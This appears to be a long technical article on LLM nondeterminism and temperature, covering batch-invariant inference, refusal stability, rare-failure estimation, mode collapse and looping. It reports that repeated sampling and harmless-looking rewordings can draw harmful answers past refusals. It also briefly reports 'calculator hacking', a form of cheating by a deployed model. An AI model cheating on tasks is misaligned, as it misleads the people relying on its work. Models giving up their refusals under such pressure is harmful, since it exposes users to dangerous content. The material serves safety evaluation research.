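Longer answers are more likely to contain a flipped token. If each token independently had a one in a thousand chance of flipping, 37% of 1,000-token answers would have no flips, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem for sampled answers either, because a small change in the probabilities can still change which token a given random number selects.

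Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

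Greedy decoding on an ordinary server is thus a randomised policy too, but its randomness comes from rounding and server load, not from the model's learned probabilities. Where rounding can change which token is chosen, the top two tokens must have almost equal probabilities, so sampling at T = 1 would choose each about equally often, whereas the greedy runs split 992 to 8.

He and colleagues also showed that the output varies because the batch changes unpredictably. The kernels that generate text usually give exactly the same result every time they process the same batch. People often mistakenly attribute the variation to the chip's many processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

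They fixed this by making the kernels batch-invariant, so that the order of additions for one request never depends on the other requests. This required new versions of three operations: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). With the new versions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, though. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with a first version of the new ones and 42 seconds after they improved attention.

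The same rounding differences affect reward training, because the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same policy. In one of the researchers' experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training when they didn't correct for this mismatch. When they made the two calculations agree exactly, training was stable without a correction, and the KL divergence between the generating and training policies was zero.

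Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added optional batch-invariant modes. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34% when they introduced theirs in September 2025. SGLang's mode can also reproduce sampled answers from a fixed seed. Operators who accept slower inference can get repeatable answers as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Users of a commercial API depend on the company to offer this.

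### Which policy a test describes

Users of current Claude and Gemini models get answers from a sampled policy. A T = 0 result from an older or open-weight model describes a different policy, even if the training is similar. If the running example at β = 1 were a deployed model and T = 0 gave its mode, testing it at T = 0 would produce only answer A, while users would get C 21% of the time.

The difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt in 1% of draws. Greedy decoding would probably never show it, and a single sampled answer would miss it 99% of the time. A tester needs 299 independent draws for a 95% chance of seeing it, but if a million users each sent that prompt once, about 10,000 of them would see it. Testing at T = 0 can also overstate the risk. If the greedy answer is dangerous but the model gives it in only 1% of draws, the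 model will fail the test every time.

A paper may report T = 0 because its code requested it, even though the API ignored the setting. If a paper compares an open-weight model at T = 0 with a commercial model that samples, part of any difference may come from decoding. Sampling repeatedly at the default setting avoids both problems and shows how much the answers vary, which a single greedy run can't.

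## How much does refusal behaviour change with temperature?

A model that samples its answers may refuse a harmful request on one draw and comply on the next. Lowering the temperature makes its behaviour on each prompt more consistent, but doesn't reliably make it refuse more often, because a lower temperature strengthens whichever choice was already more likely. In tests between T = 0 and T = 1, consistency changes a good deal, but the average failure rate usually changes little. Temperatures well above 1 weaken refusals more clearly.

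### The arithmetic of a single choice

Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses, and that it refuses with probability $p$ at T = 1. By the temperature formula, cooling raises the odds of refusal to the power 1/T:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}.$$

A refusal rate of 90% at T = 1 means odds of 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, a refusal rate of 98.8%, and at T = 0 the model always refuses.

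| Refusal rate at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 100% |
| 45% | 47.5% | 40.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's behaviour on each prompt more consistent, but not necessarily safer. At T = 0, a prompt that the model refuses 55% of the time at T = 1 is always refused, and one that it refuses 45% of the time is never refused. The average refusal rate over many prompts can rise or fall. If the model refuses half the prompts in a test 90% of the time at T = 1 and the other half 45% of the time, the average is 67.5% at T = 1, 69.4% at T = 0.5 and 50% at T = 0.

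Lowering the temperature helps most when a model already refuses almost always. A model that complies once in 1,000 draws at T = 1 complies about once in a million at T = 0.5.

Real refusals take many tokens, and a model can begin to comply and then decline, but the choice seems to come early. Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of seven open models at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. The classifier predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal.

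### One way to refuse, many ways to comply

The most probable answer can be a refusal even when most sampled answers comply. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely compliant answers. Each compliant answer has a probability of 0.09%, so the refusal is by far the most probable answer. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole answers would raise the refusal rate from 10% to about 93%.

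The model might still comply under greedy decoding, which compares tokens rather than complete answers. If every compliant answer starts with "Sure", that token has a probability of 90% and greedy decoding picks it. But if the compliant answers start with twenty different tokens, each with a probability of 4.5%, greedy decoding picks the first token of the refusal, which has a probability of 10%. A tester at T = 0 would then see a refusal from a model that complies nine times out of ten at T = 1.

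Refusals tend to share their wording. On one set of harmful prompts, Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm sorry, but I". They didn't measure how varied the openings of compliant answers were, so it is unclear how often the model refuses under greedy decoding when most of its sampled answers would comply.

### Measurements between T = 0 and T = 1

The most detailed temperature comparison is *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen 2026, first released in December 2025). It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model answered each request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

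A prompt "flips" at a given temperature if its five answers don't all get the same label. The table shows the share of prompts that flipped.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

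The average rises from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. More than half of the increase occurs by T = 0.3, so a low nonzero temperature is not a substitute for T = 0 if the aim is consistency.

Larsen also computes a stability index, the share of a prompt's answers that carry its most common label. The average falls only from 0.977 to 0.942, or from about 4.9 to 4.7 answers out of five. Temperature hardly affects the answers to most prompts, but it strongly affects those to a minority.

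Despite the greater inconsistency, the rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen cautions that high temperatures may produce less coherent answers that fail to engage with the request, which wouldn't make the model usefully safer. Another possible reason, based on the odds arithmetic, is that raising the temperature lowers compliance on prompts where the model usually complies.

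Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind. For 89.3% of them, fewer than four in five answers agreed, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models fully complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, so these requests were close to the point where a small change in probabilities reverses the greedy choice. The overall flip rates are therefore a poor guide to behaviour on the most dangerous requests.

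Some of the flips come from the judge. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for 154 prompts, yet the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1, labelled the identical texts inconsistently for nine of those prompts. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at T = 0 are therefore judging noise, and rounding errors on the server account for others. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed in a separate set of repeated greedy runs.

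The flip rate also depends on how answers are labelled. Over all twenty answers per prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but this falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. When Larsen kept only answers on which a second judge agreed, the flip rate for the two models that both judges had labelled fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this filter may also remove answers that really are borderline. A substantial share of prompts still flipped under each of these checks, at least in models of this size.

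Larsen recommends sampling one answer per prompt at T = 0, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures, and ten when a test pools several temperatures. This advice is based on how often the label from a small sample of Llama's answers matches the majority label of the full sample.

| Temperature | One answer per prompt | Three answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| T = 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
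| T = 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| T = 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the full sample at each temperature has only five answers. The advice also suits a tester who wants to know what a model usually does rather than whether it ever complies. If a model complies with a request in 10% of draws, a set of three draws will contain no compliant answer 73% of the time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured how often models fail rather than how often they switch between refusing and complying. Broadwater tested about 90 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at T = 0, 50 times at T = 0.5 and 20 times at T = 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 7B stayed broadly the same across temperatures.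 One would expect this if lowering the temperature pushes some prompts towards refusal and others towards compliance, although Broadwater didn't test this explanation.

The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, whose failure rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and 6.1% of this model's answers at T = 0 were gibberish, so the improvement may reflect less gibberish rather than more refusals. That would fit the warnings that greedy decoding works badly for reasoning models.

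Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't run one on most of them, because the companies don't let users change the temperature.

### High temperatures and refusal-gated decoding

Some developers raise the temperature above 1 to get more varied writing. Howard and colleagues tested how this affects refusals in seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters, using 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. They drew ten answers per prompt at T = 1, 1.5 and 2, and three classifier models decided by majority vote which answers were refusals.

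They then counted how many sampled answers were still coherent refusals on the prompts that each model refuses under greedy decoding. At T = 2 the average was 91.9%, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and prompt sets. Repeated sampling has a larger effect. The table shows the share of these prompts for which at least one of ten answers was a coherent non-refusal. The last column shows the results with refusal-gated decoding, the researchers' remedy.

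| Model | Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | Ordinary sampling, T = 2 | Gated, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |

The 27-billion-parameter model's refusals were less stable than the 9-billion one's, so size alone doesn't make refusals stable. But comparisons between models are rough, because each used its own filter to exclude improbable tokens. The choice of filter matters a lot at T = 2. In a pilot with Llama's usual filter, 99.97% of the answers were garbled, so the researchers switched to a different one.

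The measure counts only lost refusals, because it starts from prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. It ignores prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses when sampled, so the net effect may be smaller. For Llama, the share of answers that matched the intended behaviour (refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones) fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points between T = 1 and T = 2.

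Refusal-gated decoding uses greedy decoding for refusals and high-temperature sampling for everything else, so its refusals are nearly deterministic while its other answers vary. The server first decodes greedily and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching any of them, the server discards it and samples an answer from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text matches a whole opening, the user gets the greedy refusal.

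At T = 2, this check raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It rarely needs more than a few tokens, and the server reuses its work on the prompt, so the median delay for prompts that the model answers grew by 2.2% to 4.3%. A variant that skips the check when the model's activations make the outcome clear added at most 0.5%. Generating a complete greedy answer first preserves as many refusals but nearly doubles the time.

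With gating, at least 98.1% of the prompts that the model would answer under greedy decoding still use ordinary sampling, so the answers lose almost no variety. Using a separate classifier to pick out harmful prompts preserves about as many refusals. But on one of the three prompt sets, some of these classifiers applied greedy decoding to most of the prompts that the model would have answered.

The method gives no protection when greedy decoding complies, and it preserves needless refusals along with justified ones. It also misses refusals with unusual openings. For Qwen 2.5, the check missed 20% of greedy refusals and passed those prompts to sampling, though about four fifths of the sampled answers were refusals anyway. The tests stopped answers at 128 tokens and switched reasoning off, so they don't show how well the check works for a model that reasons at length before answering. The panel's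 labels matched the majority view of three human annotators for 45 of 50 answers.

### Rare failures at scale

A failure with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent draws, so people who want a harmful answer can keep asking until they get one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much harmful behaviour a single greedy answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, running each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

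| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts, but repeating the greedy run 10,000 times would have added little because greedy answers barely vary. The models' ranking also depends on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B up to about 1,000 samples, and to more after that.

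Judging errors build up over thousands of samples, just as real failures do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then sampling each request 10,000 times will produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, even if the model never complies. The larger figures in the table could therefore be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each at T = 0.8, and the share of requests with at least one counted failure was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the scoring method. Some of the answers counted as failures were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

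At T = 0, a model fails on the same prompts every time. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each send the same 1,000 prompts to two models. The first model samples and fails on 0.1% of draws for every prompt. The second decodes greedily and always fails on one particular prompt. Each model fails about 1,000 times in a million answers, but every user who sends that one prompt to the second model gets a failure.

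The sampled model's failures are scattered, and a user who asks again will almost certainly get a refusal. With the greedy model, every user who sends the bad prompt gets the same failure, and asking again doesn't help. But the greedy failure is much easier to find and fix, because a tester who tries each prompt once is certain to see it and can reproduce it at will. The same test has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in the sampled model, and the tester probably couldn't reproduce it.

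In this example, lowering the sampled model's temperature wouldn't turn it into the greedy model. On every prompt, the model is more likely to refuse than to comply, so by the odds arithmetic a lower temperature would remove the failures. Correlated failures arise on prompts where the model is already more likely to comply.

Users also word the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, and found that these could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A model that refuses a request at T = 0 will therefore refuse it again if the text is identical, but may answer if the request is reworded.

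### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Plain sampling is a slow way to rule out rare failures. Even 10,000 clean answers exclude only rates above about 0.03% (at 95% confidence).

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, $q$, by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens refusals. They then draw $k$ answers from $q$ and estimate the failure rate of the original model $\pi$ as

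$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge carry over into the estimate.

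A developer may also want realistic examples of a rare failure, to see what it looks like and when it happens. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that generate such examples, finds that no earlier training method beats the simple approach of sampling from the model until some failures turn up and then training a copy of the model on them.

If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure across a deployment that answers each prompt once is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This chance can be high even if every $p_i$ is small. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, it is again 63%.

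*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such risks from small tests. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimate each prompt's failure probability and look at how the largest values grow with the number of prompts. In their model, the logarithm of the largest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in a million draws and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 100,000, that factor is 5/6. Applying it twice more gives a forecast of about one in 3,000 for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts.

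Tests of this method used Claude models from 2024 and requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to give the same information. The method also assumes that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test, but attackers adapt their prompts.

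Under greedy decoding, only the choice of prompt is random, so the failure rate is the share of prompts that fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such shares using a series of increasingly severe thresholds. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, and 10% of those pass the second, then 1% pass both. The method needed as few as 200 answers and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their weights. But the researchers measured excessively long and repetitive answers rather than refusals, and they used artificially generated prompts, so their estimates are not failure rates for real users.

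The strongest evidence from real use comes from an OpenAI study that tested models under conditions close to those users face. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, had a new model write the next answer, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the resulting predictions with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

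Predicted and actual rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it had smaller errors in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

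Even this much data is too little to reliably detect very rare failures. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, so they could miss a failure that occurs nearly 30 times in every million answers.

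## How much do accuracy and variety change with temperature?

On most tests, moving a reward-trained model between T = 0 and T = 1 changes its accuracy by only a few percentage points. The two main exceptions are small models, which write much worse programs when they sample at T = 1, and reasoning models, which can get stuck in loops at low temperatures. Raising the temperature adds variety but doesn't reverse what reward training did to the model's probabilities.

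### Why the effect depends on training

If a model gives its top token a probability of 60%, sampling at T = 1 picks a different token 40% of the time. If the probability is 99.9%, sampling picks a different token once in 1,000 tokens, so short answers are nearly the same at every temperature between 0 and 1.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Base models, which have only been pretrained, often had a branching factor 2 to 5 times that of their aligned versions. At the start of an answer, the difference was sometimes nearly tenfold. Llama models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary Llama chat models.

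In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), raising the temperature from nearly greedy to high settings typically changed aligned models' scores by less than 10%, while base models' scores changed by up to 31%. Aligned models have usually been trained on example answers as well as rewards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reward training.

### Does the training target itself lack variety?

Less variety can be a disadvantage when a user makes several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which, after training on automatically checked answers, single attempts succeed more often but the chance of at least one success in many attempts falls.

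GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual objective itself causes this loss, and on their project page they call collapse "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1, which corresponds to 52.5% of the votes, makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as another that was equally common before training. When rewards are equal, a correct answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common ones.

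Their simplest experiment asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training at several values of β, all but one run ended up giving only one number. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the model already favoured. When the researchers raised the rewards of rarer good answers to counter this, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often.

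However, the target policy can't fully explain these collapses. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target favours 1 at every β, as the reference does. The runs that settled on 2 therefore moved away from the target, which means the training process also removes variety.

The remedy had a smaller effect on open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, then drew ten answers to each test prompt at T = 1. The table gives the score from a separate reward model, two measures of variety and the average number of distinct answers. RLOO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm, similar to the one the remedy builds on.

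| Training | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Remedy, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Remedy, KL arguments swapped | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training caused little collapse for the remedy to repair. It increased the variety of wording and hardly changed the number of distinct answers (standard error about 0.25). Only the variety of meaning fell, and the remedy didn't restore it. The version with swapped KL arguments did produce more distinct answers.

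In a drug-design test, the remedy raised the number of high-scoring molecules found with 10,000 reward evaluations from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The number of structurally different groups among them fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second, so the extra molecules added little or no structural variety.

### Or do models fail to reach the target?

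Dymetman explains the collapse differently when rewards are either 0 or 1. Even as β goes to zero, the ideal policy can still give any correct answer, so its answers can be quite varied. But a real network may be unable to represent that policy. Training with a small β then strongly favours any gain in correctness, and repeating one correct answer is an easy way to achieve that.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, which makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences correct. The reference policy produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy in training chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first digit when choosing the last.

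The table shows the results of training at different values of β. For comparison, the reference policy has an entropy of about 3.1, and the ideal policy in the limit β → 0 has about 2.0.

| β | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's limited memory explains only part of this collapse. It prevents a policy that is always correct from giving more than three of the nine correct sequences. The further drop from three sequences to one is a failure of gradient ascent. A policy that picks any first digit and then copies it is always correct and gives 000, 111 and 222. If it gives them in the reference's proportions, its KL divergence from the reference is lower than that of a policy that always gives 000, so it scores higher on the training objective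 at every β. But this advantage is proportional to β, so when β is small, switching to the three-sequence policy barely raises the objective.

Dymetman acknowledges a separate optimisation problem, in which even a policy that can represent the target exactly collapses at small β if training starts from the reference. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse.

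Dymetman also points out that the same limited family contains more varied policies. One minimises the divergence with the ideal policy as the first argument, which penalises leaving out any correct answer. But that policy is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference, so in this example the added variety comes with a large loss of accuracy.

The two explanations use the same formula for the ideal policy but suggest different remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues would change the rewards, because they think correct optimisation leads to a narrow policy. Dymetman would change the divergence, because the usual one leads a limited model away from a varied target. When rewards differ slightly and β is tiny, the target itself is narrow, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. When several correct answers have equal rewards and were similarly common before training, the target is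 varied, so the collapse must come from the model or the optimiser.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) also blame the divergence, arguing that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises one that lets a policy ignore parts of its target. Dymetman, a co-author, reports that the alternatives they tested give up some precision to cover more of the correct answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* makes a similar argument about GRPO, which tends to reinforce the first good solution it finds. These proposals do more than swap the arguments of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that swapping them does not train the policy to cover a fixed target.

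*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. This preserves variety among good outcomes but, without a further adjustment, also gives mediocre ones a substantial share: an outcome with half the top reward would be half as probable as the best one.

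### Greedy decoding against sampling

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 samples per question at T = 1. The table shows greedy scores before the slash and sampled scores after it. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and an AI judge compares the answers with those of another model. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

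| Test | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most tests. Its lead was by far the largest on programming, where a single bad token can break a program. If a program has 50 places where a mistake would be fatal, and sampling has a 1% chance of a mistake at each, about 39% of programs fail. Sampling lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores much less than the small models' scores, and multiple-choice scores changed little for any of the three models.

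Sampling was slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 for six of the seven models Song and colleagues tested. They suggest this is because its requests are simpler and more often ask for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's involve programming. On another set of real user requests, Llama 3 8B scored about the same on creative tasks with either method (42.2 and 42.4), but Qwen2 7B scored 39.6 with greedy decoding and 31.4 with sampling. These results don't support a general rule that creative requests need sampling.

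The decoding method can also change which of two models scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B was slightly ahead of Llama 3 8B with greedy decoding but clearly behind with sampling.

Song and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained with several preference-training methods, including DPO. Scores varied less between repeated samples on four of the six tests, which suggests that the answers were less varied. Accuracy didn't always improve, and two of the methods lowered it on MMLU-Redux. When they raised the temperature of the original model to 1.5, it did poorly on mathematics and programming but still did relatively well on open-ended requests.

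Higher greedy scores don't always reflect better reasoning. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Song and colleagues highlight a question that Qwen2 7B answered correctly with greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. In the question, a boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes and must keep the cost per class to at most $10, so he has to attend six and can miss four. The greedy answer reached 4 through invalid reasoning, by subtracting a price of 6 dollars from 10 classes.

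Later comparisons using other tests and settings gave mixed results. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had 13 models repeatedly turn programs into descriptions and back, and counted how many rounds they could sustain. They averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) found that greedy decoding beat sampling at T = 0.8 on single attempts at mathematics and programming problems.

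### Accuracy of reasoning models

Training on checked answers narrows the gap between greedy decoding and sampling. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) isolates part of the weight change produced by reinforcement learning and measures its effect on unseen problems. After 100 training steps, accuracy at T = 1 had risen from 42.8% to 56.3% and greedy accuracy from 51.2% to 55.9%, so greedy decoding's lead of about 8 points had disappeared.

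A uniform drop in the model's effective temperature explains little of the 13.5-point gain from training. When the researchers raised the decoding temperature to 1.2, which brought the entropy of the next-token probabilities back to at least its original level, the model kept 11.9 of those points. But sharpening the distribution over final answers, instead of tokens, predicts a gain of 10.2 points. Much of the improvement could therefore come from favouring final answers that were already common, which lowering the token temperature doesn't reliably do.

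Other results for reasoning models show small differences in both directions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved 95.0% of a set of logic problems with greedy decoding and 97.2% at T = 0.6, a difference only slightly larger than the statistical error. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on mathematics.

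Moderately high temperatures don't necessarily harm reasoning if the decoder excludes improbable tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) uses a filter called top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose raw scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. With this filter, six models averaged 40.2% on recent competition mathematics at T = 1.3 and 39.6% at T = 1.

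The filter matters more when the model is less certain. In a test where models had to find facts hidden in novels, different filters gave similar results at T = 1. At T = 1.5 and a length of one million tokens, accuracy was 75% with top-nσ and 48% with no filter. Without a filter, the sampler often replaced the right digits with improbable ones.

### Loops at low temperature

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their output limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on AIME problems, drawing 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. It counted an answer as looping if the same stretch of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

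Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. A model that had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on hard problems (51% of answers) than on easy ones (13%).

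They propose two ways in which learning errors lead to loops. First, the step that makes progress may be harder to learn than a step such as restating a known fact. Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five steps is right, the best it can do is give each a probability of 14% and give going back 30%. Going back is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time, although the teacher usually moves forward. Small networks trained on an artificial path-finding task with these proportions did loop at low temperatures.

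The other mechanism occurs when several next steps are equally good. Small errors make the student slightly favour one of them, and it tends to favour the same one whenever a similar choice comes up. Greedy decoding then always picks the favoured step. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

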